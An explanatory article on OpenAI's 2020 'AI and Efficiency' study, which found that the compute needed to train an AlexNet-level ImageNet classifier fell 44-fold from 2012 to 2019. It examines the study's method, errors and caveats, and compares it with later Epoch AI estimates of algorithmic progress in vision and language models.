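# OpenAI's 2020 "AI and Efficiency" study and later measurements of algorithmic progress

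## What the study set out to measure

In May 2020, OpenAI published a study of how much the computation needed to train an image classifier had fallen. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, found that matching AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, which means the computation needed halved about every 16 months. Most of the AI researchers Hernandez talked to had expected a reduction closer to tenfold.

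Training a neural network means showing it examples many times over and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, a little after each batch. All of this is arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total number of FLOP that go into training a model is its training compute. It is an amount of work, like the distance on a car's odometer. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a chip's speed.)

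The examples here come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group completed in 2009 and used for an annual contest from 2010. The contest version has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A trained model ranks the categories for each test image, a photograph that was not in its training data. Its top-5 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct label is among its five highest-ranked categories; top-1 accuracy counts only the highest-ranked category.

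AlexNet made neural networks the standard approach to image classification. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper, describe a network with 60 million parameters. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, recounts that Alex Krizhevsky trained it in a bedroom at home on a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards. Almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. Hernandez and Brown chose it as their benchmark for that reason, and because researchers still used ImageNet in 2020, which gave them a long record of results. Their threshold, "AlexNet-level performance", is 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which is what a modern re-implementation of AlexNet reaches; the original paper reported 83%.

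### Why fix the performance and count the cost

OpenAI's earlier analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, put the increase in the training compute of the largest models at 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. People debating how much money or attention to give AI had no comparable number for algorithms. Hernandez and Brown wanted a figure that policymakers could understand without knowing the field, and that would give credit to good work done on small budgets.

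Researchers usually report progress in machine learning as new best scores, which are hard to add up. Different tasks use different units, and equal gains in the same unit can mean very different things. Raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% cuts the mistakes on 10,000 images from 501 to 1, while raising it from 89% to 94% cuts them from 1,100 to 600. Benchmarks also stop being useful sooner than they used to. Models took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and seven years on ImageNet, but only nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests.

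The more serious problem is that a record score can reflect both better algorithms and greater scale. In an interview with Arden Koehler that month on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#78*, Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez pointed out that a model may beat the previous record by a percentage point simply because its makers scaled it up. Researchers like to credit the algorithm because improving it is more prestigious than scaling up.

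Classic computer science avoids this problem by judging an algorithm on the number of steps it takes. To sort a list of *n* items, a poor method needs on the order of *n*² steps, while a good one, such as quicksort, needs on average about *n* log *n*. For a million items, that is roughly a trillion steps against 20 million. Both methods return the same sorted list, so they can be compared on steps alone. This approach can't be applied directly to neural networks, because their answers are approximate and nobody has a good equivalent of *n* for the difficulty of recognising a dog. But one can choose a level of performance and compare how much computation it takes to train each model to that level. Hernandez also trained the models on the same data, so better data could not account for the gain.

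The study defined algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed performance threshold. In the accompanying blog post, OpenAI compared this progress to inflation. A unit of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012, so amounts from different years need adjusting before they can be compared.

The definition counts progress only after some model has reached the threshold. AlexNet is therefore the baseline, with a value of 1, and the measure excludes its improvement over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown thought this was a large omission. They guessed that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more. They therefore regarded 44-fold as a probable underestimate of progress in image classification, but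 they had no measurement to support that judgement.

"AI and Efficiency" measured training in operations rather than dollars or time. Institutions ultimately care about dollars, but the price of training also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and more skilful use of the hardware. The paper gives the example of DAWNBench, a contest for cheap and fast training, in which entrants cut the price of reaching 92.9% accuracy on ImageNet from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The number of operations needed to reach the same accuracy fell tenfold over the four years from 2015 to 2019. Training time has a similar defect, since a team can shorten it by spreading the work over more machines.

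Hernandez and Brown measured the computation needed to train a model rather than to run it, because they were more interested in which systems people could build than in what those systems would cost to operate. They counted operations instead of memory or parameters because, in their experience, arithmetic was the bottleneck in research. The count covers only the final training run, not the trial runs that led to it.

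### Moore's law and how to convert the rates

The paper compares the 44-fold gain with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Seven years at that pace gives three and a half doublings, or a factor of about 11. Better chips alone would therefore have made an AlexNet-level classifier about 11 times cheaper to train, compared with 44 times for better algorithms. The two gains multiply because training needs fewer operations and each operation costs less, so together they would make training nearly 500 times cheaper.

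The 11-fold figure is based on a historical rate, not on measurements of chips between 2012 and 2019. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that operations per dollar on ordinary processors had doubled very reliably every two years from 1960 until around 2000, and more slowly after that, which is why the paper uses the term "original" Moore's law. Faster chips also help with nearly everything a computer does, whereas the 44-fold figure applies to one task at one level of accuracy.

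Some authors state such trends as a halving time and others as a yearly factor, the number by which the required compute shrinks each year. To convert one into the other:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

If the compute needed halves every 16 months, efficiency improves by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, each year. Moore's law, with a doubling time of 24 months, gives about 1.4. The halving time is the length of the period divided by the number of halvings. A 44-fold gain is about 5.5 halvings, which over 84 months gives a halving time of a little over 15 months. The published figure of 16 months is therefore slightly slower than the two endpoints alone imply.

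### Earlier measurements in other fields

Earlier research had also found algorithms improving about as fast as hardware. Hernandez and Brown's main precedent is Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Grace looked at Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic puzzle), game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. In these areas, the gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

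Much of this rests on rough inference. For chess, Grace estimated how many rating points a doubling of hardware speed added, used that to calculate how much of the improvement came from faster machines, and attributed the rest to software. The problems are also not a fair sample, because people notice and write about the ones where progress is fast, and they may want to show large gains. Grace therefore advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic. Thompson and Sherry (2022) later made a similar complaint in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, writing that bold claims in the field often rested on inadequate data or narrow problems.

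Grace found "steeply diminishing progress" in many areas of machine learning when measuring progress by percentage accuracy. Grace also warned that a trend that slows down on one measure will be speeding up on another. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to train a model to a fixed accuracy, and found that it fell exponentially at a steady rate in image recognition, one of those areas.

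The best-measured precedent is mixed-integer programming, the problem of finding the best plan under linear constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as deciding which coal mines to close. Firms have sold programs for it, called solvers, for decades, and one can run old and new releases on the same machine. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) compared twelve releases of a solver named CPLEX on 1,892 real-world problems, allowing 30,000 seconds (about eight hours) for each. Bixby multiplied together the average speed-ups from each release to the next and got a total of more than 29,000-fold. Later releases of another solver, Gurobi, brought a further 16.2-fold speed-up. The combined speed-up is about 470,000-fold, or a doubling every 13 months over 21 years. Moore's law gives about 1,500-fold over the same period.

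Hernandez and Brown gave three caveats. Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi and had a reason to show large gains. The time limit probably made the total too low, because a problem that might have taken the older solvers a month was recorded as taking eight hours. The solvers' improvement was also the fastest that Hernandez and Brown knew of in any related field.

The 470,000-fold speed-up in Bixby is the product of average speed-ups between successive releases, each measured on a somewhat different set of problems, and not the result of a direct comparison between the first release and the last. Progress was also less smooth than a doubling time suggests. One release in 1998 brought a more than tenfold speed-up because its developers finally implemented about thirty years of theory that commercial solvers had left unused.

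More recent work found a much slower pace. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers from around 2001 with the best of 2020. On the 105 problems that both generations could solve within a day, better algorithms multiplied speed by about 50, or 22% a year, and better hardware multiplied it by another 20. The period studied starts after the 1998 jump, which explains some of the difference from Bixby's results.

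The measured speed-up also depends heavily on how unsolved problems are counted. In one collection of 240 problems, the old solvers failed on 149. If each failure is counted as taking the full time allowed, the speed-up is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. With heavy penalties for failure, it exceeds 8,000-fold. Koch and colleagues preferred to report the 50-fold speed-up and list the newly solvable problems separately. The AlexNet comparison follows the same rule, since it includes only models that reached the threshold.

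| Trend | Halving time | Yearly factor | Gain over seven years at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training to AlexNet level, 2012–2019 (Hernandez and Brown) | 16 months | 1.7 | 38 (measured: 44) |
| Moore's law, original rate | 24 months | 1.4 | 11 |
| Mixed-integer programming over 21 years (Bixby) | 13 months | 1.9 | 88 |
| Mixed-integer programming, about 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 42 months | 1.2 | 4 |

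The precedents make a figure like 44 less surprising. They are weaker evidence about algorithms in general, because researchers had already chosen to focus on most of these problems, as they had with ImageNet.

### What the authors declined to claim

Hernandez and Brown did not forecast such trends because they considered credible forecasting a substantial enterprise and preferred to omit it rather than treat it badly. They also left open whether the rate holds for other tasks. They suspected it would be similar for tasks with heavy investment and progress that everyone agreed was large, but they had only a few data points and called the existence of an algorithmic Moore's law an open question.

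"AI and Efficiency" also considers what might follow if the trend lasted, using Moore's law as a comparison. When Gordon Moore described his law in 1965, chips had 64 transistors, which is six doublings from one. Naively extending that trend would have predicted the smartphone, and an iPhone 11 has 8.5 billion transistors. By 2019, the efficiency of training a model to AlexNet's performance had doubled five and a half times. The researchers wrote that they were "not sure" what decades more of this progress might lead to, but having to ask the question moved them modestly towards expecting powerful AI.

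They also said that if efficiency began to improve only twofold every five years, a factor of about 1.15 a year, they would take that as a clear sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. Hernandez similarly advised Koehler and colleagues that anyone who believes progress is fast should describe in advance what slow progress would look like.

Checking for such a slowdown requires continued measurement. OpenAI set up a public list of efficiency records for image recognition and translation, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA (state of the art) Submissions* (2020), and invited other researchers to add to it. The last recorded change to the list was on 1 June 2020, less than a month after the paper came out, and the newest AlexNet-level entry is a model from May 2019.

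## How the 44-fold figure was calculated

Hernandez and Brown built most of the result from other people's code. PyTorch, an open-source library for neural networks, comes with ready-made versions of many published image classifiers, and they took MobileNet and ShuffleNet from other public code. They trained the networks on ImageNet and noted the training epoch (one pass through the training data) at which each first did at least as well as their AlexNet. Then they multiplied:

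training compute = training epochs needed × images per training epoch × operations per image

ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. Hernandez and Brown used a software tool to count the operations per image and checked its counts against other methods for several models.

"AI and Efficiency" used nearly the same settings for all the networks: batches of 256 images, 90 training epochs and the same optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). The main difference was the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move after each batch. It started at 0.01 for two older designs and 0.1 for the newer ones. As a check, the researchers tried three starting rates and three amounts of decay on one network, ResNet-18, and the suggested values worked best.

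This gave training compute figures for 16 networks. The trend uses only the six that needed less compute than any earlier network. Compute is measured in teraflop/s-days. One teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP.

| Model | Date | Training epochs needed | Operations per image (billions) | Training compute (teraflop/s-days) | Gain from fewer training epochs | Gain from fewer operations per training epoch | Total gain |
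| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.069 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

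The total gain is the product of the two columns before it. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, but it needed only 8 training epochs instead of 90. ShuffleNet's gain came more from using fewer operations per image than from needing fewer epochs. EfficientNet-b0 used nearly three times as many operations per image as ShuffleNet v2 but needed only a fifth as many training epochs.

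There were no records between September 2014 and April 2017, then two within three months. Fitting a straight line to the six points on a logarithmic scale gives a halving time of just under 16 months, which is probably where the published figure comes from.

Hernandez and Brown did not put EfficientNet through the common procedure. Mingxing Tan, one of its two designers at Google, sent them the relevant points from its learning curves. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) describes its own training recipe, with a different optimiser and automatically chosen distortions of the training images. Leaving this network out hardly changes the rate, because ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain over six years also means that the training compute needed halved about every 16 months.

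Ten of the networks never held the record, and two of them, VGG-11 (4.3 teraflop/s-days) and Wide ResNet-50 (3.6 teraflop/s-days), needed more compute than AlexNet. VGG-11's final top-5 accuracy of 86.8% was well above AlexNet's, but it needed more compute than AlexNet at every level of accuracy that AlexNet could reach.

### The arithmetic

For the first and last networks in the table, the calculation is:

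AlexNet: 90 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 3 = 2.66 × 10^17 FLOP = 3.1 teraflop/s-days

EfficientNet-b0: 4 × 0.39 billion × 1.28 million × 3 = 5.99 × 10^15 FLOP = 0.069 teraflop/s-days

Dividing AlexNet's training compute by EfficientNet-b0's gives 44. Each total includes a factor of 3 because the operations per image cover only the forward pass, in which the network turns an image into a prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, found that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass in every layer but the first.

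Two errors in the paper make its table of training compute harder to reproduce, but neither changes the 44-fold ratio. The printed formula omits the factor of 3, although the results include it. The column headed "teraflop/s-days" is actually in units of 10^15 FLOP, so it lists AlexNet as 266.1. OpenAI's blog post gives the correct value, 3.1 teraflop/s-days.

The absolute numbers are also about half of what a strict count would give. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015), which introduced the ResNet family, uses "FLOPs" to mean multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication and one addition. Its figure of 3.8 billion for ResNet-50 nearly matches the 3.86 billion in Hernandez and Brown, who evidently counted the same way. In its earlier study of training compute, OpenAI counted a multiply-add as two operations and arrived at 5.4 teraflop/s-days for AlexNet.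 This difference in counting doesn't affect the 44-fold ratio, but Hernandez and Brown's 3.1 teraflop/s-days for AlexNet can't be compared directly with figures from the earlier study.

### What made the newer networks cheaper

Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain to five improvements, mostly on indirect evidence. A thorough test would involve removing features one at a time while holding network size fixed, and they did only a little of this testing.

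Sparsity means leaving out many of the connections between layers. It was the main idea behind GoogLeNet, and ShuffleNet took it further. Batch normalisation rescales the values that pass between layers, which makes learning faster and more stable. Its inventors reported that a network using it needed one-fourteenth as many operations to match an existing network. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, the network didn't learn at all.

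Residual connections add the input of a group of layers to its output, so the layers only have to learn a correction. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a plain 34-layer network made more top-1 errors than a plain 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%), even though it should have been able to do anything the smaller network could. With residual connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

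The other two improvements are better sizing and architecture search, in which a program tries out designs automatically. Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a size closer to what AlexNet's accuracy requires, which reduced the compute needed to train it to that accuracy by a factor of 2.1. Tan and Le found EfficientNet-b0 through a search that rewarded accuracy and penalised operations per image, with a target of 400 million. The figure of 0.069 teraflop/s-days excludes the compute used for that search.

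From 2017 on, the designers of every record holder wanted networks that took little enough computation to run on phones, and these networks also turned out to take little computation to train. Hernandez and Brown briefly compared the computation needed to run networks and found a similar pace of improvement. A ShuffleNet from 2017 needed 18 times fewer operations than AlexNet to classify an image equally well, which is a halving every 15 months. Running time does not fall by the same factor as the number of operations, however. In the mobile device tests in *ShuffleNet* (2017), the network with 18 times fewer operations was only about 13 times faster.

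### Choices that move the result

The learning-rate schedule had a large effect on measured efficiency. At first, the learning rate dropped tenfold in a single step after 30 training epochs, and many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown then made the rate fall smoothly for every network except AlexNet, which kept the stepped schedule from its original paper. The smooth schedule often raised measured efficiency 2 to 4 times and barely changed final accuracy. If GoogLeNet had needed 31 epochs instead of 8, its gain over AlexNet would have been 1.1-fold rather than 4.3-fold. A smooth schedule might also have brought AlexNet to 79.1% accuracy sooner, which would make the overall gain smaller.

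The amount of compute counted for AlexNet also depends on when its training stops, because the threshold is its accuracy at the end of the run. It had already reached 78.8% by epoch 62, and the last 28 epochs added only 0.3 percentage points. If the run had stopped at epoch 62, the efficiency gain would have been 30-fold, with the required compute halving about every 17 months. AlexNet's total includes a slow final stretch, whereas the newer networks pass the same threshold early in training, when accuracy is rising fast. Hernandez and Brown noted this problem in a footnote and saw no way to remove it without making the measure much harder to explain.

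The compute figure for EfficientNet-b0 is based on only 4 training epochs. With 5 epochs the gain would be 36-fold, and with 3 it would be 59-fold. The 4-epoch count comes from a special run in which Tan shortened the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises, from 5 epochs to 1.

An error in the gain has a much smaller proportional effect on the halving time, which depends on the gain's logarithm. Over seven years, a true gain of 22-fold would mean a halving time of 19 months, and a gain of 88-fold would mean 13 months.

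The re-implemented AlexNet, which sets the threshold, is about four percentage points less accurate than the original. PyTorch trained it with a simplified recipe, and PyTorch's AlexNet documentation describes the design as "slightly different from the original one". Differences in testing may also explain part of the gap. Hernandez and Brown scored each network on one central crop of every test image, and could not tell whether the original's 83% came from the same kind of test. Epoch AI later objected that the threshold was too low. Raising it to 83% would have excluded SqueezeNet, one of the 16 networks, which finished at 80.6%. It would also have excluded the re-implemented AlexNet, leaving no baseline.

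Hernandez and Brown thought the errors mostly made 44 too low. AlexNet was the only network optimised for 79.1% accuracy, since other researchers had tuned their networks for final accuracy rather than for reaching that level quickly. The re-implemented AlexNet also seems to have started from better initial parameters than the original. Their resizing test gives some idea of how much tuning could matter. A ResNet-50 that needed 2.1 times less compute would have narrowly taken the record from GoogLeNet. They did not run a tuned comparison of all the networks, so the size of the underestimate is unknown.

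### The check at ResNet-50's accuracy

The rate might also depend on the accuracy level chosen, so Hernandez and Brown made a second comparison at 92.9% top-5 accuracy, the level of ResNet-50. They report a tenfold gain in four years and a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months for AlexNet's level, but said the rate might still depend heavily on the accuracy level.

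These numbers are inconsistent. A tenfold gain over four years is 3.3 halvings, or one every 14 months. OpenAI's public list of efficiency records gives 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger version of b0. Those two figures imply a 23-fold gain, but the list also gives the gain as tenfold.

Most of the discrepancy can be traced. According to Hernandez and Brown, EfficientNet-b1 took 71 training epochs to reach the threshold, and Tan and Le give its operations per image as 0.70 billion. So its training compute was:

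71 × 0.70 billion × 1.28 million × 3 = 1.91 × 10^17 FLOP = 2.2 teraflop/s-days

Without the factor of 3, the result is 0.74, so the listed 0.75 almost certainly counts only the forward pass, while the ResNet-50 figure counts the backward pass too. Multiplying by 3 gives 2.2, which makes the gain 17 ÷ 2.2, or 7.7-fold. If ResNet-50 needed all 90 training epochs at 3.86 billion operations per image, the gain is 7.0-fold, which over four years is a halving every 17 months, the same as the paper's figure. The paper's halving time therefore looks right for a four-year period, but its "10x" looks wrong. The tenfold fall that the paper compares with DAWNBench's prices should probably be seven- or eightfold too.

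Hernandez and Brown do not give the training epoch at which ResNet-50 reached 92.9% (their own run finished at 92.8%), and they do not show how they got the figure of 10. It may have come from their comparison of inference compute, in which EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 with a tenth of the operations per image, but this is a guess.

The length of the period is also doubtful. OpenAI dates ResNet-50 to January 2015, but the paper by He and colleagues came out in December of that year, about three and a half years before EfficientNet. A seven- or eightfold gain in that time means the compute needed halved every 14 or 15 months.

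So the plausible range is about 14 to 17 months, which still agrees with the result at AlexNet's level after the corrections. The evidence is weak because it rests on two networks, one of them closely related to the network behind the 44-fold figure. EfficientNet-b1 may also not have been the network that needed the least compute. Tan and Le report 93.3% top-5 accuracy for the smaller b0, which is above the 92.9% threshold. If b0 reached the threshold within 127 training epochs, it would have needed less compute than b1.

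### Translation, Go and Dota 2

Outside image recognition, Hernandez and Brown had only pairs of systems to compare, and the gains were faster.

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Gain | Period | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
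| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

The threshold for translation is a BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with human ones. Seq2Seq scored 34.8 in 2014. The Transformer, the design behind most later language models, took about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train in its smaller version, and its authors told Hernandez and Brown that it passed Seq2Seq's score about 20% of the way through. The gain is then:

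4.0 × 10^19 ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) = 61

These inputs are rougher than the ones for ImageNet. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the Transformer paper, estimates compute by multiplying training time by the number of chips and their estimated sustained speed. The Seq2Seq figure matches an estimate OpenAI made in a similar way, and OpenAI warned that this method can easily be off by a factor of 2. OpenAI also set no limits on training data for translation entries in its public list, though it allowed only ImageNet for vision entries, so better data may account for some of the gain.

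A larger issue is that Seq2Seq's score came from five networks combined. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) got 34.81 with all five and 30.59 with a single network. Training five networks takes five times as much compute as training one, so using five accounts for a factor of 5 in the 61, leaving about 12-fold. Under the study's definition, that factor of 5 is a real saving, because one such network did not reach the threshold. But a single larger network might have reached it with less compute than the five, in which case 61 would be too high.

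For Go, Hernandez and Brown compared two DeepMind programs that learned by playing against themselves. AlphaZero's whole training run used an estimated 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and it matched the older program after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. Multiplying 4.4 by 700,000 ÷ 390,000 gives a reduction of about 8 times. The 4.4 again comes from OpenAI's earlier study, whose estimates were meant to be correct only within a factor of 2 to 3.

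The Dota 2 result is the least informative about algorithms. OpenAI Five, which learned to play this team video game, beat the world champions on 13 April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that its training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days (770,000 teraflop/s-days) of computation by then. OpenAI then trained a new copy from scratch, called Rerun, which needed about 150 petaflop/s-days between 18 May and 12 July. But the original had trained for ten months while the game changed about every two weeks and OpenAI repeatedly altered the network, whereas Rerun had the final version of everything from the first day. Some of the fivefold saving therefore came from knowing in advance what to build, and Hernandez and Brown could not determine how much. The two-month period used to calculate the halving time is also questionable, because Rerun finished three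 months after the championship match. OpenAI uses the three-month interval in the blog post, which gives a halving time of 39 days instead of 25.

Hernandez and Brown warned that the Go and Dota 2 figures cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of single research groups, so they belong to a different regime from the rates in vision and translation. They added that a further threefold gain in Go, or fivefold in Dota 2, over the next five years would be enough to keep the overall rate above that of image recognition. They gave no such warning about the translation figures, although one of those figures spans only a year and both end with the same Transformer paper.

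## Why Epoch AI's estimates are faster

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI used a different method to study ImageNet. They estimated that the training compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, compared with every 16 months in OpenAI's study. That is a 2.5-fold reduction each year instead of 1.7-fold, or about 650-fold over seven years.

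Erdil and Besiroglu used data from 124 published ImageNet classifiers instead of training networks themselves. They recorded each classifier's top-1 accuracy, date, training compute and number of training images, taking at most three networks from any paper. They left out re-implementations of older networks because they found the reported accuracy unreliable. They also left out networks found by architecture search, which they expected to respond differently to scale.

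They then fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on compute, data and the year:

top-1 accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Compute and data are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The equation then gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to AlexNet's actual 63%.

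The year terms represent algorithmic progress, since they let a later network score higher with the same compute and data. Each year adds 0.159 to C. Halving the compute subtracts 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. The time in which progress makes up for that loss is:

halving time = ln 2 × 0.154 ÷ 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months

To measure the uncertainty in their estimate, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to random resamples of their data. The mean halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. OpenAI's 16 months is well inside that interval, so the gap between the two estimates may not be real, and Epoch AI describes them as consistent. A halving time of 16 months would require a year coefficient in C of 0.080 instead of 0.159, which is also within that coefficient's 95% interval of 0.028 to 0.212.

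### Is the threshold too low?

Erdil and Besiroglu nonetheless expected Hernandez and Brown's method to understate progress, partly because AlexNet's accuracy is a low bar. An older design can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so a newer design saves little. At a demanding threshold the older design may need an enormous amount of compute, and the saving looks huge. (They give AlexNet's top-1 accuracy as 36.7%, which makes the bar look even lower, but that is its error rate.)

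An appendix to their paper lists the halving time at five thresholds:

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

Epoch AI concludes that the choice of threshold can change the estimated pace about tenfold. But nearly all of that variation comes from the last row. At 60%, roughly AlexNet's level, the halving time is still less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so by Epoch AI's own figures the low threshold does not explain the gap. Hernandez and Brown's second comparison, at ResNet-50's accuracy, didn't give a much faster rate either.

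The figures in the appendix also seem to be predictions from the fitted equation rather than separate measurements, because the equation's coefficients closely reproduce the first few rows. The coefficients suggest why the halving time falls so sharply at the highest accuracies. For a dataset the size of ImageNet, σ(D) was 0.86 in 2012, so under this equation no amount of compute could have taken a 2012 design to 88%.

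### Do faster software libraries matter?

Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is that software libraries such as Nvidia's cuDNN have become much faster at standard neural network operations. They argue that an old network re-implemented on a modern library benefits from those improvements, which would hide some of the progress since 2012.

Hernandez and Brown counted operations. A faster library performs the same operations in less time, so it doesn't change their count. The objection would be a good one if they had compared training times.

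Erdil and Besiroglu also mostly counted operations. Otherwise, they multiplied training time by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation, often 30%. Better libraries can introduce errors into these estimates. If a better library raises actual utilisation from 20% to 40%, the same training run takes half as long, so assuming 30% both times makes its compute appear to halve when it hasn't changed. This could make their estimated rate of progress too fast, but only through the networks whose compute they estimated from training time.

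More recent evidence also suggests that software libraries play a small part. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found that savings in operations tracked savings in training time well, which leaves little of the time saved to be explained by software.

### Different networks and training recipes

The choice of networks is a more plausible reason for a real difference. Hernandez and Brown's trend follows six record holders, most of them small networks for phones. The Epoch AI dataset includes very large vision Transformers trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. It leaves out EfficientNet-b0, the network behind the 44-fold figure, because architecture search produced it. Erdil and Besiroglu wanted to judge each design at the scale its inventors had chosen, where its advantages would show, whereas Hernandez and Brown judged modern designs at an accuracy well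 below what those designs were built for.

The two studies also treat training recipes differently. Hernandez and Brown used nearly the same settings throughout, so their measure misses most of the improvement in recipes between 2012 and 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu used published results, which include each team's own recipe, so better recipes count as progress. This should make their rate faster, but neither study shows by how much.

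### The estimate for language models

Epoch AI next applied the approach to language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected scores for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They took most of the scores from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They measured performance by the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next.

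They started from a known relationship between loss, the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D), and let the effective value of each grow exponentially with time:

loss = A ÷ (effective N)^α + B ÷ (effective D)^β

A model from a later year behaves as if it had more parameters (N) and more data (D) than it really has. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of the two effective quantities add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, the compute needed to reach a given performance would halve every 8 months.

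Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The 22,000-fold figure that other authors quote from this paper comes from extrapolating the trend over 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues point out that nothing in the data shows a gain that large, or even one of 10,000-fold. They estimate that the Transformer alone gave a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 46, which equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. That interval includes the adjusted figure of 12-fold for Hernandez and Brown's gain in translation, but not their original 61-fold.

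The vision and language results agree closely, but they are not independent. Epoch AI researchers produced both with the same kind of equation, so an error in its assumptions would affect both.

### Whitfill's objection

One such assumption is that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so that every laboratory's methods are equally good in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can make the estimate too high or too low.

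If laboratories with more compute also have better methods, their models do well for both reasons. But the equation doesn't account for the difference in methods, so the effect of better methods gets counted as an effect of compute. This overstates the effect of compute and makes the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. The estimate could also be too high, because a laboratory with very good methods may not need to spend as much on compute to stay ahead.

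In Whitfill's simulations, efficiency actually improved by 45% a year. The standard approach gave estimates of 16.5% when the correlation between better methods and larger datasets was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, since they depend on how much laboratories differ.

There is some evidence for the second case. In experiments that hold methods fixed, β, the exponent for data, is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the rate could be overstated by a factor of nine. If that factor applied to the whole rate, the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months. But the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the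 models in their data.

This problem also affects the 2022 vision estimate. It does not affect Hernandez and Brown's in the same way, because they did not need to estimate how extra compute affects accuracy.

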